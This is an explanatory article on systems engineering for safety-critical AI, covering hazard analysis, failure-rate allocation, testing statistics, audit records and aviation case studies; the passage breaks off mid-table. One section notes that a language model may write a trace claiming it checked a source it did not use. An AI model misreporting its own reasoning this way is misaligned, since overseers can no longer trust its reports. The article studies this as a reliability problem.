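# Systems Engineering for High-Stakes AI Deployment and Audit Records

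## How systems engineering is applied to AI

Systems engineering is the practice of designing a whole system, including its people and procedures, by starting from what the system must achieve and working out what each part must do and how often it may fail. It developed through work on missiles, aircraft and spacecraft. Researchers and engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where an error can kill, injure or cause a large loss, and where a good average test score is a poor guide to how the system will perform on the next flight or patient. They treat the AI model as one part of the design, along with its data, the surrounding software and the people who act on its output.

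Engineers who apply systems engineering to AI settle ten things, roughly in this order: the mission, the constraints on the design, the operating envelope, the hazards, the reasoning the system must carry out, the failure rate the deployment can tolerate, how to divide that rate among the parts, the checks, the records, and the rules for later changes. They often return to an earlier stage because of something they discover at a later one.

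To illustrate the steps, suppose an airline gives its technicians an assistant that runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. A technician asks how to replace a fuel pump on a particular aircraft, and the assistant finds the procedure in the maintenance library and displays it with a summary. Manufacturers revise their procedures, and the library keeps the old versions for the record, so the assistant might retrieve an outdated one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sketch this case, in which the search returns an old procedure, the model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and no single component appears to have failed. The airline and its numbers below are invented.

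### Origins in missile and space programmes

The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, traces the approach to the American ballistic missiles of the 1950s. Each designer on the Atlas and Titan programmes was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole system, and problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but it couldn't do so here because the missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

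The Minuteman missile was the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract. NASA set up its own programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. A general military standard, MIL-STD-882, followed. Its 1977 edition, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements*, replaced an edition dated 15 July 1969.

The founders of the field separated safety from reliability. A valve's reliability is the probability that it meets its specification, which an engineer can measure on a bench. Its safety depends on what surrounds it, and Leveson considers it meaningless to ask whether a valve is safe without that context.

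### Mission, constraints and operating envelope

A mission is the outcome that the whole system, including its people, exists to achieve for a stated user in a stated setting. The airline might write its mission as "Technicians do every job by the procedure in force that day, and find that procedure faster than they do by searching manually." "Answer maintenance questions accurately" would be a worse mission, because an assistant could achieve it even if an aircraft left the hangar with the wrong repair.

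Constraints are conditions the design must respect, such as laws, time limits and available hardware. For example, the airline's assistant might have to run on the tablets already in the hangar, respond within ten seconds, keep the manufacturer's manuals on the airline's own servers and let only people sign off work.

The operating envelope, which aviation and driving engineers call the operational design domain, is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The airline's envelope covers two aircraft types, manuals in English, typed questions from certified technicians and a working connection to the library. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers of all AI systems define such an envelope. Without one, she argues, nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many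 possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general.

What a failure means also depends on whether it occurs inside the envelope. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use a standard relation from requirements engineering in *From Failure to Alignment*. The relation, D, S ⊨ R, means that a machine that meets specification S satisfies requirements R under assumptions D about the environment. If a failure occurs inside the envelope, engineers must change the machine or refine the requirement, whereas a failure outside it means that an assumption about the environment has broken. In their simulated braking system, failures involved small child pedestrians, people crossing from left to right and bad weather. They took the failures in extreme fog as a sign that the envelope needed clearer limits.

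A developer may be tempted to hide an embarrassing failure by redrawing the operating envelope to exclude the conditions in which it occurred. This is legitimate only if something keeps the system from operating in those conditions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a detector for this purpose will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. Detection is easier for the airline than for a carmaker, because a few lines of ordinary code can confirm the aircraft type and the library connection.

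### Hazards

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The airline's main hazard is that an aircraft returns to service after maintenance that did not follow the current procedure. This does not always cause harm, because many revisions change only wording. Khlaaf distinguishes the hazard from the risk, which combines the hazard's probability with its severity.

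The older way to look for hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each component, engineers record how it could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the rest of the system, and how to detect and prevent it. One row of the airline's worksheet might cover the search index returning an old revision because it never received the new one. The technician would then follow outdated steps. Checking the revision against the library's list would expose the error, and doing so before display would keep the outdated steps from reaching the technician. Pan and colleagues extend the FMEA worksheet to AI by adding rows for unsound reasoning, corrupted memory and unsafe actions.

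FMEA is weak on accidents in which no component fails. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in such an accident. The sensors on its legs that were meant to detect touchdown also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

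System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and works down. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that rule the hazards out. They write a constraint by inverting a hazard: an aircraft may return to service only after work that followed the procedure in force.
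2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. Here the manufacturer sends revisions to the library, the library feeds the assistant's index, the assistant guides the technician and the technician works on the aircraft.
3. They examine each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four: a necessary action does not come, an unsafe one does, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The assistant might show no procedure, show a superseded one, show the right one after work has begun, or cut it off before the final inspection.
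4. They write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could arise.

In one such scenario, the library publishes a revision at noon, and the assistant's index refreshes at midnight, as specified. All afternoon, the assistant compares old procedures with its outdated index, finds that they match, and labels them current. An FMEA row headed "index fails to refresh" would not cover this case, because the index refreshes on time. The remedy is a new constraint requiring the assistant to check the library itself when it displays a procedure.

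Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the use of STPA on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has only recently begun. In an early trial, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

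### Required reasoning

Required reasoning specifies what the system must infer, which inputs and steps are acceptable, and when it must abstain. Older expert systems followed explicit rules that an engineer could inspect, whereas a language model produces a trace, a sequence of intermediate statements, plans or tool choices that can differ between runs. The airline therefore writes down the steps the assistant must follow: identify the aircraft, find the procedures for the task, look up in the library which revision applies to that aircraft on that day, and display that revision with its number. If any step fails, the assistant must decline and refer the technician to the records office.

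Pan and colleagues make the soundness of this process a requirement of the system. They define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that repeated requests, within a stated envelope, yield conclusions whose traces are sound given the available information, grounded in checked sources, complete enough for the task and consistent with one another. Under this definition, a right answer that follows an invalid trace is a failure. For example, the assistant could display Revision 12, which is in force, but choose it only because 12 was the highest number among the search results. If the manufacturer later issues Revision 13, finds a mistake in it and reinstates 12, the same shortcut will produce the withdrawn Revision 13. A test that scored only the answers before Revision 13 was issued would not have revealed this flaw.

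By the same definition, a justified abstention is a success, such as when the assistant declines to name a current revision because the library connection has dropped. An assistant that declined every question would be useless even though it misled nobody, so the airline also limits unjustified abstentions to, say, 1 in 50 lookups.

A serious objection is that a written trace may not show how the model reached its answer. The model may settle on Revision 12 through internal processing that the trace doesn't reflect, then write that it checked the library. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that a fluent trace can be written after the conclusion was reached, and that testing whether the trace determined the conclusion cannot guarantee that it did. They tie each step to an earlier premise or to a verified result from a tool.

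The airline can then look for evidence in the library's log instead of the model's text. The log either contains a query for that procedure at that time or does not. A matching entry can show that a valid justification existed before the technician saw the answer, but not that the model relied on it. This limitation hardly matters for revision numbers, because ordinary software can block any document without a matching log entry. It would matter a good deal for an assistant that diagnosed engine faults, because much of the inference leaves no outside record and engineers could check only part of the process.

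### Requirements on forbidden behaviour

In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that AI needs negative requirements, which state what a system must not do under any conditions, as well as the usual requirements for what it shall do. Their thesis, for the US Naval Postgraduate School, concerns unmanned undersea vehicles, whose operators often cannot intervene because underwater communication is slow and intermittent. Their examples include forbidden types of target, prohibited manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, and regions that a vehicle may not enter without authorisation. They propose deriving each prohibition from a hazard or a policy, tracing it to tests, enforcing it in a separate software component that stays fixed while the mission software changes, and checking it again after every update.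 They offer this as a concept and did not try it on a vehicle.

Khlaaf explains that ordinary requirements are not enough to ensure safety because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to position itself in the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

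The airline's list might prohibit the assistant from ever labeling a procedure current without a fresh confirmation from the library, changing a number such as a tightening torque, or signing off a job. No amount of testing can show that these failures will never happen, but the airline can get closer to that guarantee by removing the assistant's ability to cause them. It gives the assistant no credentials for the sign-off system, and a small conventional program copies the torque values straight from the source. Pan and colleagues likewise want permissions and independent gates that the AI cannot waive. No mechanical check can enforce a rule such as "never write a misleading summary", so the airline has to accept some rate of misleading summaries.

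### Failure tolerance and allocation

Failure tolerance is the highest rate or severity of a defined failure that is acceptable in a deployment. The airline first defines a failure as a technician starting work from a superseded procedure that the assistant supplied, then sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 lookups. With 200,000 lookups a year, that allows 20 failures. If 1 revision in 50 affects aircraft safety, a serious failure would occur about once every two and a half years. The airline may decide that this is too often, or it may find that technicians searching by hand already do worse. Pan and colleagues caution that most failures in AI systems that act on their own are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which is a reason to set a separate limit for severe failures.

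Allocation divides the system's tolerance among the parts that could cause the failure. The airline lets the search return a superseded procedure in 1 lookup in 100, lets the automatic check miss 1 in 20 of those, and relies on technicians to miss no more than 1 in 5 of those the check misses. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10,000 lookups. The technician is the human fallback, a person the design relies on to catch what the AI cannot. Aerospace engineers have set an error limit for a neural network by dividing a tolerance in the same way.

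The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. If the search and the check both read the same stale index, the check misses every error of that kind, and the rate rises to 1 in 500. If technicians stop looking at revision numbers once the screen displays "current", they no longer catch errors, and the rate is 1 in 2,000. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

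### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the system meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements serve the mission. The airline verifies its assistant by testing it on questions with known answers. It validates by watching a shift at work, and might find that technicians print a procedure in the morning and still follow the printout in the afternoon, after the procedure has been revised. The assistant could then meet every requirement while the mission fails because technicians are using outdated copies. The National Academies advise that a separate team do the verification and validation and collect its own data.

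Testing alone strains when the tolerable rate is low. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. If an expert takes five minutes to confirm each answer, 30,000 trials take 2,500 hours.

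Allocation greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but only if the parts fail independently. By the same rule, the airline needs about 300 trials without a failure for the search, 60 for the automatic check and 15 for the technicians. Testing the parts separately does not show whether their failures are independent. The trials must also be independent of each other. *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment or operators can make robot trials correlated, and that the bound does not establish how a system will perform when conditions shift. In the airline's case, 30,000 questions written from 300 templates may provide little more evidence than 300 questions would.

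Engineers can find faults sooner by concentrating tests on conditions where they expect failures, which Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. The airline would focus on procedures revised in the past day, near-identical titles and library outages. It can't infer the failure rate in the hangar from these tests unless it knows how often each condition arises there.

### Audit artefacts and change control

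An audit artefact is a document or dataset that the operator keeps so that someone else can check a claim about the system. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), written at the US research organisation MITRE, describes a plan that combines many of these artefacts: the mission and expected uses, testable requirements with their rationale, the risk assessment, the protocol for verification and validation, and protocols for managing versions, changes, issues and monitoring. The operator updates the plan for as long as the system is in use.

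Traceability is the ability to follow the links from a mission need to a requirement, a design choice, a test and an event in the field, and back again. An inspector at the airline could start from a wrongly fitted pump and trace the error to the lookup, the index version, the check that should have caught it and the test that the check had passed. This requires provenance records, which show where data, a model or a decision came from, what was done to it, by whom and when. An attestation is a signed statement that a given step ran on a given input and produced a given output, and cryptography can make it hard to forge.

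Failure records also need to be compared with records of how much a system was used. Pan and colleagues analysed California road tests from December 2017 to November 2019, counting disengagements, the occasions on which a self-driving car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements of four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58 and the highest rate, 0.593 per thousand miles. Similarly, an airline that logs how often its assistant returns the wrong procedure, but not the total number of lookups, cannot tell whether the assistant is improving.

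Record-keeping can itself go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a hazard-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and two outputs attributed to different versions of the model without anyone noticing.

Engineers can assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Outsiders have reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind.

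All of this evidence concerns one configuration of the system. Change control rules determine which changes need review and retesting before release. Pan and colleagues recommend that operators document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. For the airline, a new typeface on the tablets would need little retesting, while a third aircraft type would change the operating envelope. An updated language model may change everything, so the airline would need a good argument that the results of its 30,000 trials still apply to the new version.

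### Whether the methods transfer to AI

Engineers disagree about how much of the systems engineering used for missiles and aircraft applies to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a growing body of work in favour of applying it, and notes that frontier AI in some deployments already fits a common definition of a safety-critical system, because its failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. Pan and colleagues hold that reliability engineers can begin without new statistical methods, but they also consider new measurements urgent.

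Khlaaf names two limits. First, tolerable risk is hard to determine because machine-learning models fail in novel ways that vary from run to run, and engineers cannot quantify these failures as they do those of control equipment. Second, many of the techniques that build confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, did not carry over to these models when she wrote in 2023. Both limits arise because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to find the rule by which it selects a revision, but no line of code in a language model contains such a rule.

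Khlaaf also considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. Hardware engineers devised it for parts that break at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures come from the design and persist until someone changes it. Pan and colleagues use FMEA anyway, but mainly to find faults, including faults at interfaces and in the conduct of AI agents. Khlaaf's objection rules out using FMEA to estimate failure probabilities for a language model, but FMEA can still help find faults.

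A 2025 National Academies report attributes the difficulty to machine learning itself. Learned components have significant error rates, and many work in open worlds, where they encounter new things even within their intended operating conditions. Training data replace a written specification, and the data are always incomplete. Engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar inputs only on examples they have thought of, and they cannot check before deployment that those it encounters later will be similar. The report concluded that the machine-learning components available at the time fell short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training gives little weight to rare events.

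Khlaaf and the National Academies would both keep the existing methods. Khlaaf builds on a later edition of the 1969 military standard. The National Academies keep the V-model, a standard diagram that shows requirements going down one side and the matching tests going up the other, but they change its contents. Designers would list the situations the system will encounter, set an accuracy target for each, specify the training data, and keep collecting new cases and retraining the system after release.

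The numbers are disputed more than the steps that organise the work (mission, envelope, hazards, prohibitions, records). This is less of a problem for Leveson's tradition than for reliability engineering, because she has long preferred qualitative analysis. She argues that engineers who know enough about a design error to give it a probability should remove it instead. The airline can follow her advice for the index that refreshes at midnight, but it cannot remove every misleading summary. For those, it still needs to set a maximum rate and have some way to show that the assistant stays below it.

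## Setting an error limit for an aircraft's sign detector

Aviation engineers set a part's maximum failure rate by working back from the harm its failure could do. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this practice to a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case to recognise No Entry signs at airports. Pai starts with a limit on failures per flight hour and derives the share of camera images in which the network may miss a sign, and the number of images needed to test it. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats consecutive images of the same sign as independent, which they are not.

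### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The network belongs to an emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to them, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. A camera films the route ahead, and the network checks each image for a No Entry sign. A short piece of conventional software counts the detections and confirms the sign if there are enough. A controller then alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves automatic braking out of the derivation. The pilot, who watches for signs and slows down near them, is the first barrier, and the warning is a second one in case the pilot is distracted.

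Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) presented the system as a case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai keeps its parameters. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed it covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds a pilot needs to react, then another 20 metres as it brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. The network must detect signs up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm a sign. The system uses 12 images for this, which implies roughly ten images a second.

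### From harm to a failure rate

A quantitative safety objective is the highest average probability of a harmful event allowed for a design. The more severe the event, the lower the limit. The table's limits for airliners come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The last two columns, which concern software, follow Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

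| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |

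Rushby explains the strictest figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft that flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. Suppose each aircraft has 100 possible failures that could destroy it. If the designers expect none of these failures in the life of the fleet, each must be rarer than about 1 in a billion hours. The limits also depend on what people already tolerate. In its 2011 guidance for the lightest single-engine aircraft, the FAA used their accident record to derive a limit of 1 in a million for a catastrophic failure, a thousand times more lenient than for an airliner. The limit for a minor failure is 1 in 1,000 for both.

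Dmitriev and colleagues classed a missing No Entry warning as minor because the pilot is still looking out of the window. The classification depends on how the network is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assigns a similar detector to level D when it informs pilots, but to level B or A when its output feeds a system that steers the aircraft by itself. For minor failures, the FAA accepts ordinary industry practice and does not ask airliner manufacturers to prove the 1 in 1,000 figure. Pai's example therefore demonstrates a method on a minor failure, for which conventional equipment would need no such calculation.

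To allocate the limit, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. Here the top event is a malfunction of the warning. It could come from the cockpit's warning system, the braking controller, other hardware, or the sign detector, which consists of the network and the software that counts its detections. These parts work in series with no backup, so one failure is enough to lose the warning.

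Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which had equated a missing warning with the loss of the warning system. A warning can be missing while all the equipment is working if the network does not recognise the sign.

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed the detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. They assumed an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so they halved the limit to 2 in 10,000. Pai keeps this number and states it per taxi operation, although the halving makes it a limit per sign.

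When a failure can happen only in one phase of a flight, such as taxiing, the FAA's 2024 guidance applies the limit per flight instead of averaging the risk over the hours in the air. The detector therefore takes up two-fifths of the 1 in 1,000 limit. Averaged over the four-hour flight in the case study, it would take up only a tenth. In a comparable allocation, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a failure to detect a runway as major and allows 1 in 10,000 per approach.

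### Why conventional software has no failure rate

Engineers do not normally put software errors into a fault tree, because these errors come from the design and not from random wear. Exhaustive testing would find them in a simple system, but a complex one has too many states to test.

Aviation therefore gives software a development assurance level, from A for the most dangerous failures to D for minor ones, with E for software that cannot affect safety. The level determines how thoroughly developers must check the requirements, design and code for mistakes. The objectives include reviews, tests and links from each requirement to the code, and an independent team must do some of this work. The counts in the table come from DO-178B, a 1992 guideline that DO-178C later replaced.

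In this arrangement, failures have tolerable rates, but the objectives all concern correctness, and a higher level only adds more objectives. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. He draws on earlier work to suggest that the evidence supports a claim of perfection, meaning that the software will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Level A work makes perfection more probable than level B work does, and engineers can convert the remaining doubt into an estimate of the failure probability.

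Nobody expects perfection of a sign detector. Even if its developers follow every procedure, a trained network will be wrong about some images that were not in its training data. Pai therefore gives it a failure rate as well as a level, and defends this departure from normal practice as follows. The network itself is not random, since an identical image always produces an identical output. The randomness lies in which images the airport happens to supply. The probability of failure is the combined probability of all the images that the network gets wrong:

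P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every image x to which the network responds incorrectly

One could write the same sum for an ordinary program with a bug, so the formula alone does not justify treating a network differently. The better justification is that, in practice, engineers can remove a bug once they find it, whereas a network's remaining errors are spread over images that nobody can list.

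Pai expects regulators to require such rates for learned components, and European guidance has already proposed linking these rates to safety objectives. The industry standard for these components was still a draft in October 2026 and was due to be published on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

### From one sign to one image

The limit of 2 in 10,000 applies to whole signs, but a developer trains and tests a network on single images. To connect the two, Pai uses the rule for confirming a sign. If the software needs at least 6 detections among the 12 images, in any order, then it misses the sign when the network misses 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If each image is an independent trial with the same p, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

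P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

The factor pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability of one particular pattern with i misses, and C(12, i) is the number of such patterns. Seven misses can fall among 12 images in 792 ways. With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The terms for eight or more misses add about 0.3 in 100,000, for a total of about 5 in 100,000.

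The calculated failure rate reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. On these assumptions, a detector whose network misses one image in ten would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit.

The number of detections needed for confirmation is a design choice. Pai estimates that the tolerable miss rate per image would fall to about 0.087 if the software needed 7 detections and rise to about 0.177 if it needed 5. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a different probability distribution. By the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

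Read literally, one of Pai's ten requirements rules out a network that meets the others. It caps the share of missed images in any set of 12 at 0.187, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12, so it allows at most two misses. A network that exactly meets the main requirement, with p = 0.1, would miss three or more images on about 11% of approaches, and the software would still confirm nearly all of the signs on those approaches.

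### The number of test images

A developer can measure the network's miss rate only on a sample of images, and the true rate at airports may be higher. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over n independent samples differs from the true value by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the greatest acceptable chance of such a discrepancy, the formula rearranges to:

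n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the breaking point of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai halves it as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012. A network with a measured error rate of 0.1 in the test would then have a true rate of at most 0.112, unless the sample was very unlucky. For δ, Pai chooses 1 in 1,000, the order of magnitude of the original safety objective. The test therefore needs ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) images, which rounds up to 26,393.

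The tolerance has a large effect because the formula squares it. Without the safety margin, about 6,600 images would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer images. With the same margin and δ, the approximation would require roughly 7,000. All these figures depend on the images being independent and representative of the airports where the aircraft will taxi.

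### Correlated errors between images

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If low sun washes out the sign in one image, it probably does so in the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the network would detect the sign in all 12 images or in none. The detector would then miss 1 sign in 10, the same rate at which the network misses the sign in a single image, and 500 times the limit.

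Partial correlation between images causes much of the same harm as full correlation. In the table, the miss rate per image stays at 0.1, and only the correlation between any two images from the same approach changes. The two middle rows use the beta-binomial distribution, a standard extension of the binomial in which the miss rate varies from one approach to the next.

| Correlation between images | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
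|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 100,000 | a quarter |
| 0.1 | 8 in 1,000 | about 40 times |
| 0.5 | 7 in 100 | about 360 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.1 is small, and the true figure for consecutive images may well be larger. Nobody has measured it for this system, because Pai did not build or test a network.

The assumption also makes safety look easy to achieve. Going from a minor failure to a hazardous one makes the limit 10,000 times stricter, yet the binomial formula would lower the required miss rate per image only about fourfold, from 0.124 to about 0.03. So small a reduction would be enough only because the formula treats 12 views of one sign as 12 separate chances.

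Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series and that the condition of independence "is not met", but defends the assumption in two ways. First, Pai argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, a network that is consistently wrong. Since the requirements follow mathematically from the limit, Pai reasons, they meet it by construction, and so will any network verified to satisfy them. Second, Pai uses the binomial model only to write the requirements. Developers must check the finished detector against all ten using realistic, correlated images, and may not use the binomial model for that check.

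The second argument is much stronger. One of the ten requirements is the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, so a detector that passed every check would be good enough. But it would be good enough because of that limit on whole signs, and it is unclear what the 0.1 adds.

A network miss rate of 0.1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A network could miss the sign in every image on 1 approach in 1,000, perhaps because the sign has faded, and miss only scattered images on the others. Its overall miss rate could still be 0.1, but its detector would miss at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the limit. Another network could always miss the sign in the first six images, when the sign is farthest away, and always detect it in the last six. Its miss rate would be 0.5, but its detector would never miss a sign. A miss rate of 0.1 is still a reasonable target early in a project,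 before there is a detector to test, provided that nobody later offers it as proof of safety.

A second network might not solve the problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) compared the errors of separately trained vision networks and found it hard to bring their correlation below 0.5, even with different training data and designs. Errors are probably even less independent when a single network processes nearly the same scene 12 times than when different networks process the same scene.

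The FAA's general rule is stricter than Pai's model because it counts failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure. The rule forbids a single failure only where the outcome would be catastrophic, so it does not rule out a minor warning system. It would be a serious obstacle for a manufacturer that wanted to use the same calculation for automatic control.

Researchers on automated driving have tried to model the correlation instead of assuming there is none. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case in which a separate formula connects errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors, and the formula can change with the driving conditions. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, miscalculates its speed and turns left in front of it. For the sign detector, this approach could mean one calculation for clear daylight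 and another for low sun. Each would need its own data, so the method would require more data than a single binomial formula.

### Exclusions and remaining tests

Pai also assumes that the camera works and stays correctly aligned, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. The derivation covers only approaches where a sign is present, so it excludes false alarms. Pai acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic.

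The omission of false alarms particularly affects the choice of 6 detections. If missed signs were the only concern, the best rule would be to alert the crew after a single detection, since the network would then have to miss the sign in all 12 images to cause a failure. Requiring more detections is meant to avoid warning pilots about signs that do not exist, because pilots who receive many false warnings may start to ignore them. Without an estimate of the false alarm rate, nobody can say whether 6 is a good compromise.

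The paper derives requirements but does not show that any network meets them, and Pai leaves a full validation of the method to future work. A developer using the method would have to train a network, collect images from the intended airports and run the tests. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that results on a finite test set cannot be enough for aviation, because they may not distinguish a network that has learned to recognise a runway from one that relies on some accidental feature of the images. Similarly, if every No Entry sign in the data stood beside the same kind of kerb, a network might learn to detect the kerb instead of the sign.

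The 26,393 images are also hard to collect because images from one approach are correlated. A strictly independent sample would take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, so testing whole approaches might be just as practical. By the 3/n rule, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show at 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit of 2 in 10,000. At the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 12,800 independent images, and these would establish only the miss rate per image. The developer would save about 2,200 approaches but would still have to prove how misses on individual images combine over an approach.

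## Guaranteeing correct outputs in aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers can check a neural network for collision avoidance far more thoroughly than one that looks for signs, because they already have a table of correct answers. ACAS X is a new family of systems that warn of nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. Its designers computed the best advisory in advance for every point on a grid of possible encounters. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the resulting table is too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can reproduce most of it in less memory, but gives the wrong advisory in some encounters.

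Researchers at the German Aerospace Center find each of these errors before flight and store the correct advisory alongside the network. This combination, called a Safety Net, agrees with the table at every grid point, but most real encounters fall between grid points.

### The table of advisories

One version, ACAS Xa, is meant to replace the current system, TCAS II, which often raises false alarms. It advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. From this model they compute a score Q(s, a) for each advisory a in each state s, which describes how the two aircraft are placed and moving. In flight, the software picks the advisory with the highest score:

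advisory = arg max Q(s, a), over every advisory a allowed in state s

The rules exclude some advisories, such as an order to climb straight after an order to descend steeply.

The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after designers thinned the horizontal table about 180-fold, it needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare this with the 512 megabytes in a recent flight management computer.

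The method was tested on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS has five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. It uses a separate small network for each of 40 combinations of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are closest. Each network covers every combination of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, a total of 53,792 points. VCAS has nine advisories and uses one network for each previous advisory. Each of its networks covers 4,053,465 points.

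### Building a Safety Net

The engineers train the network on every point in the table. They then run it on every point and compare its advisory with the table's. Where the two differ, they store the point and the correct advisory in a lookup table. In flight, the software checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

In this invented example with six points, the pilot's own aircraft is flying level, and the other aircraft will be closest in 20 seconds.

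| Position of the other aircraft | Correct advisory | Network's advisory | Stored in lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 feet above | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | No |
| 200 feet above | Descend | Descend | No |
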